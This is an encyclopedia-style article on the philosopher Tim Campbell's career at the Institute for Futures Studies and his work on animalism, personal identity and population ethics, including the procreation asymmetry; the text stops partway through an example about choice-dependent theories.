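# Tim Campbell, philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies: career and work

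## Career, research posts and collaborators

Tim Campbell is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS), a research foundation in Stockholm. He received his doctorate from Rutgers University in 2015 and has worked in Sweden since at least 2016. On his staff page, Campbell describes his subject as the evaluation of different possible futures, in three areas: population ethics, personal identity, and the evaluation of radically new kinds of subjective experience. Most of his papers are on the first two areas.

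Population ethics is the study of how to evaluate, and choose between, outcomes that differ in how many people exist or who they are. Older theories of justice took the people as given and asked how to divide benefits and burdens among them. But present choices affect both the number of future people and their identities, as Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues (2022) stress in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Campbell co-edited. The effect on numbers is easy to see in family planning or child support. Less obviously, a large policy change affects identities, because it alters who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are eventually born. Suppose one generation wastes its resources, and later people have lives barely worth living. With more care, different people would have existed, and their lives would have been excellent. The waste seems wrong, yet it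 made nobody worse off, because the people living with its results would otherwise never have existed. This is a case of the Non-Identity Problem. Gustaf Arrhenius, the director of the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) and a regular co-author of Campbell's, uses it to introduce the field in the institute's interview about the book, also titled *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*.

### Rutgers and the first paper

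In 2010, five years before he received his doctorate, Campbell and the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan published "Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning" in the journal *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*. The paper argues against the view that each of us is identical to a human organism. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists a 2016 chapter with the same title and nearly the same abstract, in Stephan Blatti and Paul Snowdon's collection on animalism. The chapter is very likely a reprint or a light revision. The directory lists nothing by him between the two.

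Campbell defended his dissertation, "Personal Ontology and Bioethics", at Rutgers in October 2015. Personal ontology is the branch of metaphysics concerned with what kind of thing a person is, such as an organism, a brain or a mind. Judging by its title, the dissertation dealt with the same topics as his paper with McMahan, and population ethics became prominent in his work only later.

It is unclear who supervised Campbell's dissertation. He names no supervisor on his staff page or PhilPeople profile, and neither page includes a curriculum vitae or mentions a post before Stockholm. He and McMahan worked together early in his career, on a joint paper in 2010, but this is not evidence that McMahan supervised him.

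PhilPeople lists two works under Campbell's name that are probably by namesakes, since neither resembles anything else he has published. One is an essay on comedy and conflict from a volume about the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, and the other is a study of how counsellors decide when they have a duty to warn a third party about a client. The other entries fit the work that IFFS reports from him. They include two 2017 reviews of ethics books and a 2019 chapter on whether health services should give less weight to saving newborns than to saving young adults. He also edits the "Persons" category of PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing.

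### Stockholm and the climate ethics programme

The earliest dated record linking Campbell to Sweden is a PhilEvents notice for the conference *Personal Identity and Public Policy*, held at Corpus Christi in Oxford on 1 November 2016. He organised it with S. Beard of Cambridge University and gave his affiliation as IFFS and Stockholm University. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity, sponsored the conference. No dated post is known for the period of about a year between his Rutgers defence and this notice.

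The Swedish government founded the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in 1973, after a decade of debate about how present ways of living affect later generations. According to the institute's *About us* page, it began as part of the Prime Minister's Office and became an independent research foundation in 1987. The government still appoints the board and pays a subsidy. Each director writes a research programme for four to six years, and research councils and other outside funders pay for much of the staff. The institute has grown quickly and has 108 employees and 74 projects, according to its Swedish-language annual report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025). Because grants pay for so much of the work, the projects are the best guide to what Campbell has done there.

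The first and best documented of these was Climate Ethics and Future Generations. At its launch, the Institute for Futures Studies announced a grant of 4,257,000 euro from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences, and a plan for six years of work by 26 core researchers. The aim was to bring moral and political philosophy together with economics, sociology and demography. Work began in 2018. The institute's web page for the project gives 2023 as the end date, while the preface to the sixth volume of the programme's working papers gives 2024.

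Campbell held a postdoc (a junior research post for people who have recently finished a doctorate) in the programme. He already held it in spring 2019, when the Institute for Futures Studies wrote its *Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, and still held it when the institute wrote its *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. The institute wrote both reports for the foundation that was funding it, so its description of itself as a world-leading hub deserves less weight, but the reports are the best available evidence of who worked on what.

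The programme had three themes, and Campbell worked in all of them. One was the foundations of population ethics, where researchers have found sets of moral principles that look compelling individually but contradict one another. Researchers in the programme studied how to escape these paradoxes, including whether it would help to restate the principles as claims about what people ought to do instead of which outcome is better. On this theme, Campbell worked with Krister Bykvist, professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University, on the claim that there is a reason not to create unhappy people but no reason to create happy ones.

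Climate justice was another theme. One of its questions, which comes from the Non-Identity Problem, is whether emissions can wrong future people without harming them. A paper by Bykvist and Campbell bears on this question by defending the idea that an act can harm or benefit a person without making that person worse or better off than they would have been. Campbell also wrote a working paper on contractualism and future generations with Arrhenius and Emil Andersson, another of the programme's postdocs. The Institute for Futures Studies published it in the programme's fifth volume. Under the version of contractualism that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. It is far from obvious how to apply this to people who do not yet exist and may never exist.

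The part of the programme headed "From theory to practice" dealt with demography, public opinion and decisions under moral uncertainty. Campbell wrote with the demographer Martin Kolk and the philosopher Julia Mosquera about whether everyone can have a right to a large family. He also ran an attitude survey with Arrhenius, Bykvist and the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China.

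The two reports also show that Campbell was working on at least two of his three 2025 papers on procreation years before they were published. The institute presented his argument with Kolk and Mosquera as a result in 2019, under the title "Pronatalist Policies and Future Generations", and included a paper with Bykvist on the philosopher Johann Frick's defence of the procreation asymmetry among its results for 2021. Both were published in journals only in 2025. The third paper, written with Patrick Kaczmarek, appeared the same year and addresses the same asymmetry.

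### The Mimir Center and later projects

From 2023, Campbell is listed in three more projects. The information below about their leaders and grants comes from the 2024 annual report and the institute's announcements and web pages.

| Project | Years | Leader | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Ethics and Future Generations | 2018–2023 or 2024 | Gustaf Arrhenius, with Krister Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, €4,257,000 |
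| Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | 2023–2025 | Karim Jebari, then Joe Roussos | Through Effective Giving, SEK 11,200,000 |
| Ethics of coordination | 2023–2026 | Krister Bykvist | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, SEK 10,902,000 |
| Transformative ethics | 2025–2029 | Krister Bykvist | Swedish Research Council, SEK 11,962,000 |

The Mimir Center covers the widest range of topics of the four. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* describes basic research on the long-term future of civilization, on topics ranging from the management of outer space and the risk of social collapse to relations between humans and animals. Another topic is personal identity and emulated minds, which would run as computer simulations of a brain. This is close to the subject of Campbell's dissertation, though the institute does not say which topics each member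 took on. His 2025 survey article on the "hinge of history", a supposed period of unusual influence over the long-term future, falls within the center's field.

"Ethics of coordination" starts from the familiar problem that many people's actions together cause serious harm through climate change, while each action adds almost nothing. Philosophers have tended to place the duty either on individuals or on the group, and the project aims to develop a theory that includes both kinds of duty and explains how they are related.

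Campbell is also a member of "Transformative ethics", with Bykvist, Mosquera, Anders Herlitz and H. Orri Stefánsson. It is his longest current commitment and the only one of the four projects with a term beyond 2026. The Institute for Futures Studies' list of research projects gives the central question as how anyone can make an informed choice without grasping what the outcome would be. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and the annual report adds devices that would give people new senses. Campbell had already worked on this problem for some years. His 2020 article "Transformative Experience and the Shark Problem" deals with two claims by the philosopher L. A. Paul. She holds that nobody can compare being a parent with not being one without grasping what each is like, but that anyone can judge being eaten alive by sharks to be bad without knowing what that is like. The difficulty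 is explaining why ignorance prevents the first judgment and not the second.

The staff page and PhilPeople both currently list Campbell as a researcher. The date he stopped being a postdoc is uncertain. The notes on the editors in the handbook by Arrhenius and colleagues list him as a research fellow, which would put the end of his postdoc in 2021 or 2022, though the different titles may not reflect different posts.

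Campbell's staff page is a weak source for anything recent. On it he still describes the climate ethics programme as current and lists as forthcoming both the article with Kolk and Mosquera, published in 2025, and a comment on global health, published in 2022. Parts of the page must therefore be about four years old or more. It is reliable for his doctorate and broad interests, but the work he says he is "currently" doing, on how a larger population affects climate change, belongs to an earlier stage of his career.

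### Three edited books

Campbell has co-edited three volumes, two of which honour Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who died in 2017. Campbell edited those two with McMahan, James Goodrich and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Oxford University Press published them. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) linked the metaphysics of personal identity to ethics, and its fourth part set the agenda for population ethics.

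*Principles and Persons* (2021) covers a similar range of topics to Parfit's book, including whether personal identity matters morally, which attitudes to time are rational, what well-being consists in and what reasons people have for acting. Campbell's chapter, "Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics", examines what follows for ethics if a person's existence just consists in physical and mental events and their relations. It connects the subject of his dissertation with the one he took up afterwards.

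*Ethics and Existence* (2022) contains twenty new essays inspired by Parfit, most of them about the ethics of causing people to exist. Philosophers had hardly discussed this subject before Parfit began writing about it in the 1970s. One chapter, which PhilPeople lists as "On Theory X and What Matters Most", concerns the goal Parfit set for population ethics, which was to find a theory, "Theory X", that would avoid all of the field's implausible conclusions and paradoxes.

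The third book is *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), a 648-page volume that Campbell edited with Arrhenius, Bykvist and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. Work on it started before the climate ethics programme did. In 2019 the institute expected the book to appear in 2020, and in 2021 it expected it that December. Arrhenius and Finneron-Burns are the only editors who speak in the interview about the book, so the opinions there are theirs and not Campbell's. The chapters do not represent the editors' views either. Arrhenius points out that an anthology of this kind has no single message, and its contributors disagree even about whether existence can benefit the person who exists.

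The handbook has three parts. "Ways Out of the Paradoxes" covers the Non-Identity Problem, the Repugnant Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. In the Mere Addition Paradox, the seemingly harmless step of adding people whose lives are worth living leads towards that conclusion. "Philosophical and Methodological Assumptions" examines the premises behind such problems. "Applications" uses the theories to address practical questions. In this part, Sarah Conly argues that overpopulation can justify some state measures against having many children, and Mosquera considers what the Non-Identity Problem means for creating people with disabilities.

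## Arguments from cases about persons and their interests

In his papers on persons, Campbell mostly argues from particular cases, some medical and some invented. He picks a case about which people have firm judgements and asks which general theories fit those judgements. In his early work, he uses this method to ask what a person is. Later he uses it to ask what is good or bad for a person, and whether anyone can know this in advance.

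### Animalism and the problem of two subjects

In *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, a revision of their 2010 article, Campbell and McMahan (2016) argue against animalism, the view that each of us is identical to a human organism. "Identical" means one and the same thing, so animalism goes further than the idea that we have bodies or depend on them. Campbell and McMahan argue that each of us is only a part of an organism. They use "person" to mean any individual of the kind to which we most fundamentally belong, whatever that kind is, to avoid assuming an answer in the definition.

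An older argument against animalism uses an imagined brain transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would apparently go with it and leave your old organism behind, in which case you were never that organism. Because some philosophers distrust conclusions drawn from science fiction, McMahan turned to actual cases of conjoined twins.

Animalists raise their own objection to the view that you and your organism are distinct things that occupy the same space and consist of the same matter. The organism would have every physical feature that makes you conscious, so it would have to be conscious too, and each of your thoughts would have two thinkers. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, adds that you could not know which of the two you were, because the organism would also believe that it was not an organism, and it would be wrong.

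Campbell and McMahan reply that the person and the organism do not consist of the same matter. Assuming for simplicity that the mind is the brain, they hold that a person is the set of working brain areas that are necessary and jointly sufficient for the capacity for consciousness. On their view, the organism is conscious only in the way that a car honks, by having a part that does.

But the objection also applies on a smaller scale. A brain can survive as dead tissue, whereas the "functional brain" that Campbell and McMahan identify with the person stops existing when it loses the capacity for consciousness. So while someone is alive, there might be two conscious things in the same part of the skull. Campbell and McMahan answer that the two never exist at the same time. When a functional brain loses that capacity, its matter begins to compose a different object, a mere brain. Olson had once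 defended animalism in the same way, by saying that a corpse is a new object that begins to exist when the organism dies.

Campbell finds a different version of the view more promising, on which a person is the set of particles whose physical properties determine what that person's experience is like. He also has some sympathy for the more drastic idea that mere brains do not exist, and that there are only particles arranged in the shape of a brain.

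### Three kinds of conjoined twins

Dicephalus occurs when a fertilised egg divides incompletely, producing twins fused below the neck. The best-known pair, Abigail and Brittany Hensel, have two heads and one torso. Each has her own character and private mental life, and each feels and controls only her own side of the body. They have two hearts and two stomachs, but one liver and a single circulatory, immune and reproductive system. Campbell and McMahan count two persons and one organism. Both twins are related to the organism in the same way, so there is no ground for identifying only one of them with it. They cannot both be identical to it, because they would then be identical to each other. Campbell and McMahan conclude that neither twin is an organism and, since the twins are the same kind of thing as everyone else, that no person is an organism.

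Animalists most often answer that the twins are two overlapping organisms, because some of their organs are duplicated. Campbell and McMahan point out that the duplicated organs below the neck serve both twins. If one heart failed, the other could presumably supply the whole body. Blatti (2007), in *Animalism, Dicephalus, and Borderline Cases*, suggests that dicephalus is a borderline case, with more than one organism but fewer than two. Campbell and McMahan find it hard to make sense of a fraction of a living organism.

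Another option is to count the twins as one person with a divided mind. Removing one head would then be a terrible injury to someone who survived it. Campbell and McMahan think it would obviously be a killing. They claim only that this moral judgement reflects a prior conviction that the twins are two people, not that it settles the matter.

In craniopagus parasiticus, a second head with a truncated neck and no body grows upside down from the top of the first. The organs below the first head keep the second alive, but it does not contribute to their functioning. In one of the very few recorded cases, the second head smiled and blinked before surgeons removed it, but Campbell and McMahan could not establish whether anyone had carefully tested it for consciousness. They therefore imagine a case in which the second brain develops normally and can think and speak. There would then be two persons,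 so an animalist would have to identify a second organism, and the only candidate is the second head.

Some animalists accept that a living head can be an organism. They regard the brain stem, which regulates other organs, as the core of an organism. Campbell and McMahan respond with a modified case in which the second head has a complete cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, but only the parts of the brain stem that consciousness requires. This head would contain a person but would not be an organism by these animalists' own standard.

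Campbell and McMahan also think the standard is mistaken, and they cite a real patient as evidence. Doctors diagnosed a four-year-old boy as brain dead, and his mother had him cared for at home. When Alan Shewmon examined him more than fourteen years later, only ghost-like tissue and fluid remained of his brain. Yet with a ventilator, feeding and basic nursing, he had grown, healed wounds and overcome infections. So a human organism can apparently live without a brain stem. By contrast, a severed head cannot renew, clean or oxygenate its own blood, even if its brain stem works perfectly. They conclude that if surgeons severed a person's head and kept both parts functioning, the person would go with the head and the organism would remain with the body.

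Cephalopagus is the reverse of dicephalus, with one head and two bodies. In one reported case, the twins had a single cerebrum but two brain stems, two hearts and two spinal cords. They died twenty minutes after delivery. Campbell and McMahan imagine a variant in which the cerebrum supports a normal self-conscious mind and each half of the body has its own stomach and other organs. They count one person and two organisms. The person cannot be identical to both organisms, and there is no more reason to identify the person with one than with the other.

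Cephalopagus also challenges the usual animalist account of dicephalus. Animalists who count two organisms in dicephalus do so because of the duplicated organs and the two brain stems, and cephalopagus has both. They must then count two organisms in cephalopagus and so, by their own theory, two persons thinking every thought. The problem of two subjects returns, and it is harder to solve because both thinkers are organisms, so an animalist cannot say that one of them is the wrong kind of thing to think, or that one thinks only by having the other as a part.

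### Replies from Boyle, Olson and Francescotti

The philosopher Alexandria Boyle rejects the premise that cephalopagus involves two organisms. She agrees with Campbell and McMahan that dicephalus involves one, and argues that the same reasoning applies to cephalopagus. On the main accounts in the philosophy of biology, an organism is an integrated whole. Its parts cooperate in metabolism, for example, or a single immune system monitors and tolerates them all. Twins who share much of their circulation meet these conditions as a single whole.

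Each twin also cannot be a further organism within the whole. Any biological rule that makes the left heart part of the left twin makes the right heart part of her too. The supposed organisms would have exactly the same parts, so there is no good reason to count more than one. Campbell and McMahan had argued that surgeons could separate cephalopagus twins into two living organisms, but this does not show that there were two before the surgery. Taking a cutting from a single plant also produces two plants.

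Boyle's argument solves the problem that cephalopagus poses for animalists, because it implies that there is only one organism with one mind. But it also rules out the reply that dicephalic twins are two overlapping organisms, so animalists have to accept that such twins are one person with two separate mental lives. According to Boyle, the same is true of many other conjoined twins with two working brains, including most of those joined at the chest, the most common kind.

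Olson rejects a different premise, that two mental lives require two persons. In *The Metaphysical Implications of Conjoined Twinning* (2014), he argues that the twinning arguments assume the point at issue, rely on dubious assumptions or add nothing to more familiar arguments. In *Partial Twinning and the Boundaries of a Person* (2023), he says that the Hensel twins are probably two overlapping animals. But if one animal did have two normal brains, he would count one person, who could be awake in one brain and asleep in the other. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that nobody has given a credible account of what the two persons would be if they were not animals.

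Much of Olson's paper, on which Campbell commented before publication, is about Campbell and McMahan's account. They say that a person consists of the brain areas that are necessary and jointly sufficient for consciousness. But people can remain conscious after losing either hemisphere, so neither hemisphere is necessary and neither can be part of the person. The rest of the brain is not sufficient for consciousness without them. No set of areas meets the definition, so there are no people.

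Olson has a similar objection to the version Campbell prefers. For a picture made of a million pixels to look different, some pixels must change, but no particular pixel has to. If experience works the same way, no specific particles would have to differ for an experience to differ, so the definition picks out nothing.

A better definition of which parts of the brain are directly involved in consciousness might meet these two objections, and Olson allows that someone may yet find one. But he also objects that the parts involved in remembering are unlikely to be exactly those involved in conscious experience. If a conscious being must consist only of the parts involved in consciousness, and a remembering being only of those involved in memory, then nothing can both be conscious and remember. Campbell and McMahan could restrict the requirement to consciousness, but they would need to explain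 why consciousness is special.

A third reply accepts that extreme cases of dicephalus involve two persons and one organism. Francescotti (2022), in *Who are "we"?*, argues that animalists need only claim that a person who occupies exactly the same space as an animal, as people generally do, is identical to that animal. Twins who share an organism could be exceptions, so he rejects the inference from their case to everyone else's. Animalists who think that we are essentially animals would have to say that such twins are of a different essential kind from other people, though Francescotti sees no reason why their moral status would differ.

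The twinning cases therefore make animalism harder to accept but do not refute it. The argument from dicephalus is the better of the two, because Boyle's count of organisms strengthens it and weakens the argument from cephalopagus.

### Personal identity and impersonal ethics

Ethical conclusions may also follow from what a person is. Campbell discusses this in *Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics* (2021), his chapter in the first of the two volumes on Parfit. The chapter starts from Parfit's Reductionist View, on which a person's existence and identity over time just consist in physical and mental events and their relations, with no soul or other deep further fact. According to Parfit, everything that makes someone the same person over time can be described without mentioning that person.

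Parfit then argued that Relation R, not identity, is what matters when people care about their own future. Relation R is his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, such as the links between an experience and the later memory of it. Connectedness comes in degrees, and a person may be only weakly connected to their self forty years later. The unity of a single life is therefore less deep than people suppose, and the boundary between lives seems less deep too.

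This matters for a standard objection to utilitarianism. Critics such as John Rawls complain that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by letting a gain to one person make up for a loss to another, as if both belonged to a single life. If the separateness of persons is a shallow fact, this complaint has less force, and the case is stronger for an ethics concerned with how much good there is and less with who receives it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, quotes Parfit's general conclusion that "our reasons for acting should become more impersonal". Such an ethics can also explain why wasting resources is wrong in the Non-Identity Problem, where nobody ends up worse off.

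Someone who accepts the metaphysics can still challenge the inference. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, thinks Parfit is mistaken in the last step, from claims about personal identity and Relation R to impersonal consequentialism. The view that a person is part of a brain does not settle this either, because even if two people are two brain parts, how much the boundary between them matters morally is still an open question.

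### Saving newborns or young adults

If psychological connections matter and come in degrees, the badness of death may depend on them too. McMahan holds that how bad a death is for someone depends on how much good life they lose and how strongly they are psychologically connected with the future self who would have enjoyed it. A newborn has hardly any such connections, so McMahan thinks death is typically worse for a young adult, even when the newborn loses twice as many good years. The rival Deprivation Account measures the badness of a death only by the good life lost, so it implies that the newborn's death is worse.

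Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, disagrees here with his former co-author. The principle he attacks is Young Adults over Newborns. It requires us, other things being equal, to save one individual from dying as a young adult in preference to saving another from dying as a newborn, even if the newborn would gain twice as many years of full-quality life. He argues that anyone who accepts this must reject at least one of three other claims:

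- **Saving Newborns from Death:** we ought to save a newborn, even if the child will then die at 30.
- **Weak Life Extension:** we ought to give one newborn a life of 80 years in preference to giving another a life of 70, if the years are equally good.
- **Acyclicity:** if we ought to choose one health intervention over a second, and the second over a third, then it is not the case that we ought to choose the third over the first.

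The proof uses two newborns, Alex and Ben, who both have a fatal disease. Only one of three medicines can reach the clinic.

| Medicine | Years Alex lives | Years Ben lives |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

If we compare the medicines two at a time, Y is better than X because it gives Alex 30 years and takes none from Ben. Young Adults over Newborns favours Z over Y, because Z saves Alex from dying at 30, when he would lose 40 years, even though Ben dies as a newborn and loses 80. But Weak Life Extension favours X over Z, because 80 years for Ben is more than 70 for Alex. So we ought to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is a circle.

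Campbell gives two reasons not to accept the circle. First, someone who followed it might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original medicine and less money, though he concedes that careful planning could prevent this. Second, suppose Z is the right choice when all three are available. If Y is then withdrawn, X becomes the right choice, although Y has no bearing on whether to give 80 years to Ben or 70 to Alex. The same kind of reversal occurs if X or Y is the right choice among the three. He concludes that we should give up Young Adults over Newborns, because it is less plausible than any of the other claims.

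McMahan cannot easily respond by rejecting the first claim, because he accepts it. A death at 30 may be worse than a death at birth, but a child who lives to 30 still has a better life than one who dies at birth.

The step from Y to Z is more open to dispute, since Alex and Ben are both newborns when the choice is made. A defender of priority for young adults could say that priority depends on how developed the patients are at that time, which would give no reason to favour Alex. Campbell answers that McMahan and the bioethicist Joseph Millum assess a death at the time it would occur. He adds, following the philosopher John Broome, that judging by the time of action would make people's choices inconsistent over time. His argument therefore works best against the principle as McMahan and Millum understand it.

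### The shark problem

The case of Alex and Ben assumes that we can compare lives by their length and quality. L. A. Paul thinks we cannot do this in advance for some choices about our own lives. She calls an experience transformative if it is radically different from anything the person has had before and nobody can know what it is like without having it. She illustrates this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and does not know what it is like to see red.

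Paul holds that people cannot evaluate some unfamiliar experiences, such as parenthood, before having them, but she makes an exception for being eaten alive by sharks. Mosquera and Campbell (2020) argue in *Transformative Experience and the Shark Problem* that this exception creates an implausible discontinuity between the outcomes people can evaluate and those they cannot. Unfamiliar experiences could be arranged in a long series, each slightly more horrible than the one before, ending with the shark attack. If nobody can evaluate the first and everybody can evaluate the last, then at some point a very small increase in horror must make an experience possible to evaluate.

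Mosquera and Campbell conclude that Paul is under pressure to give up either her claim about parenthood, which is central to her theory, or her claim about sharks, which is very hard to deny. They also reject her explanation of why the shark attack is an exception. A defender of Paul could still try to explain the difference by what people come to want. Parenthood may satisfy some of the deep new preferences it creates and frustrate others, whereas a shark attack has no such benefits to weigh against the harm.

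## Arguments about creating happy and miserable people

Almost everyone believes that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable. Many also believe that nobody has to create a person just because that person would be happy. The procreation asymmetry combines these two beliefs, setting aside effects on everyone else. Some philosophers state it in terms of reasons. They hold that morality gives people a strong reason to avoid creating someone miserable, but none to create someone happy. This version is stronger, because there can be a reason to do something without a duty to do it.

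The asymmetry is hard to explain. If the misery in a life counts against creating it, one would expect the happiness in a life to count in favour. An explanation has to show why it does not, without assuming a similar asymmetry. It also has to account for the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose someone can create a moderately happy person, a different, very happy person, or nobody. If creating either person is morally on a par with creating nobody, creating one seems to be on a par with creating the other, yet there seems to be a reason to create the happier person. Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the asymmetry is appealing only at first sight and is not part of mature common sense.

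In his papers on the subject, written with Bykvist and with Kaczmarek, Campbell mainly tests other philosophers' arguments and does not propose a theory of his own.

### Better or worse for people who never exist

In his book *Inclusive Ethics*, Ingmar Persson argues that there are merely possible beings, which never exist, and that not existing is worse for them than having a good life. This would be one way to justify creating happy people. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), Bykvist and Campbell reject his argument.

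Persson's wording compares two facts that cannot both hold, so they first repair it. The first premise of the repaired argument is that non-existence is neither good nor bad for a being that never exists. The second is that anything neither good nor bad for a being is worse for it than something good. It follows that non-existence is worse for such a being than a good life.

This argument is valid, but they doubt both premises. Being neutral for someone is different from having no value for them at all. Water at zero degrees is colder than water at ten degrees. The number seven has neither a positive nor a negative temperature, but it is not colder than anything because it has no temperature at all. Non-existence may likewise have no value for a merely possible being.

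It is also unclear what merely possible beings are. Imagine a child, Tommy, who has a painful condition and a miserable life. Persson wants to say that never existing would have been better for Tommy, because things would then have been neutral for a merely possible being. If that being is Tommy, then something with no location or causal powers could have been a flesh-and-blood child, which Bykvist and Campbell find implausible. If it is not Tommy, its situation does not show what would have been better for him.

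Persson also compares beings that never exist to infants born without the capacity for consciousness. Such an infant would seem to be better off with a good conscious life, and he thinks the same is true of a being that never exists. But the infant, unlike that being, is at least a living animal. And if each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, which is close to the view that Campbell defended with McMahan, even the infant would not benefit, because giving it a working brain would bring someone new into existence.

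Bykvist and Campbell argue that there can still be a reason to create happy people, because a life can be good for the person who lives it without being better for them than non-existence. Persson objects that such a reason would disappear if nobody acted on it, since there would then be no one to benefit. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the reason could depend only on what would happen if someone did act. Their argument is useful to people who reject the stronger version of the asymmetry, according to which there are no reasons of this kind. Persson responded in *Reply to Bykvist and Campbell on Possible Beings* (2021).

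### Frick's conditional reason

In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick accepts the asymmetry and tries to explain it, as he had in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote. In his view, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them.

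Frick's main principle is that there is a moral reason to make it true that, if one creates a new person, that person's life is worth living. The reason applies to the whole "if" statement, and a would-be parent can satisfy it by giving a child a good life or by having no child. Two rules connect it to particular choices:

- If the parent will unavoidably create the child, there is a reason to make the child's life worth living.
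- If the parent cannot make the child's life worth living, there is a reason not to create the child.

If a child would unavoidably be miserable, it follows that there is a reason not to create the child. Neither rule gives a reason to create a happy child, since the parent acquires a reason to make the child's life go well only once it is certain that the child will exist.

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) find this account more plausible than earlier ones but deny that it explains the asymmetry. Frick needs to show that there is no reason to create a happy child, but his principle and rules leave open whether there is one.

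A parent who creates a happy child also satisfies the principle, as does someone who creates nobody, so both do something that there is strong reason to do. Both options then look excellent, whereas the asymmetry was based on the thought that nothing counts in favour of creating the happy child. Frick could restate the principle as a reason to satisfy the "if" statement rather than violate it. The restated principle would not apply to a choice between a happy child and no child, since neither option violates the statement. But some other reason might still favour creating the happy child.

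Frick argues that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. He holds that reasons to give someone well-being are grounded in that particular person, so if the person never exists, nothing grounds the reason. But by the same logic, a parent who decides against having a miserable child would have had no reason for the decision, since the child never exists. Frick avoids this by allowing that there can be a reason, for the sake of a child who will never exist, against an outcome in which the child exists and suffers. He does not explain why there cannot also be a reason, for the child's sake, in favour of an outcome in which the child exists and is happy. Bykvist and Campbell therefore conclude that he relies on a further asymmetry that in effect restates the original one.

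*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes much the same objection. It adds that the comparison with promises is disrespectful to people, because breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is only neutral. *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) also questions such comparisons, including one with justice, according to which nobody has a reason to have children merely to increase the amount of justice in the world.

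To solve the Non-Identity Problem, Frick suggests that anyone who creates a person has a reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible. This would explain why it is better to create the happier of two possible people. But hardly any life goes as well as possible, so a parent would have something to regret even if their child had a very good life, and nothing to regret if they had no child. Bykvist and Campbell point out that this seems to give the parent a reason not to create the child.

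No reply from Frick is known. He could say that every explanation stops somewhere, and that complaints are a good place to stop. A miserable person can complain about the decision to create them, while someone who would have been happy but was never created cannot complain. The objection would then count against his claim to have explained the asymmetry, but not against the asymmetry itself. Elliott Thornley finds this idea about complaints deeply appealing but calls it incomplete, because the asymmetry gives no guidance when creating a person would also benefit or harm people who already exist.

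### Choice-dependent theories

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, examine a case of that kind. Their targets are choice-dependent theories, on which whether an act is permissible depends on whether the agent performs it. There are three main ones:

- **Moral Actualism:** an act is permissible if no alternative would be better for actual people, meaning everyone who exists or will exist given what the agent in fact does.
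- **Conditional Maximization:** an act is permissible if no alternative would be better for the people who would exist if the agent performed it. Caspar Hare proposed this theory in 2007.
- **Stable Actualism:** if some option is best both for actual people and for those who would exist if the agent chose it, then only options of that kind are permissible. This theory comes from Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*.

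Moral Actualism seems to yield the asymmetry, because creating a miserable person makes things worse for someone actual, while failing to create a happy person does not. But the theory has strange results. If someone decides not to create a miserable person, it implies that creating that person would have been permissible, since the person is not actual. And if the only options are to create Adam at −5 or Eve at −100, whichever the agent chooses is wrong and the other would have been permissible. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024) adds a case in which a utilitarian who counts only actual people must make choices that are worse for everyone who counts.

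Conditional Maximization implies that creating a miserable person is wrong whether or not anyone does it, but also that both options are wrong in the case of Adam and Eve. Stable Actualism does not settle that case, because neither option meets its condition. Spencer offers two ways to extend it to such cases. Under Hardline Actualism, every option is wrong, while under Hierarchical Actualism, the agent should choose the option with the least regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available outcome for the people who would exist under it. Creating Adam has a regret of 5 and creating Eve a regret of 100, so creating Adam is permissible.

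### Wilma's case

Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Having a child, even a miserable one, would meet her emotional needs. If she took a cure before conceiving, her child, Pebbles, would be happy, but the cure would be very expensive and would seriously harm Wilma's health. The totals in the table count non-existence as zero.

| Option | Wilma | Pebbles | Total | Regret |
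|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | does not exist | 10 | 2 |
| Have a miserable child | 12 | −1 | 11 | 1 |
| Take the cure and have a happy child | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

Suppose Wilma stays childless. Under Moral Actualism, only her well-being then counts. It is 10 but would have been 12 if she had had a miserable child, so staying childless is wrong. But if she had had the miserable child, Pebbles, then Pebbles's well-being would have counted too. The total would have been 11 when 12 was possible, so having Pebbles would also have been wrong.

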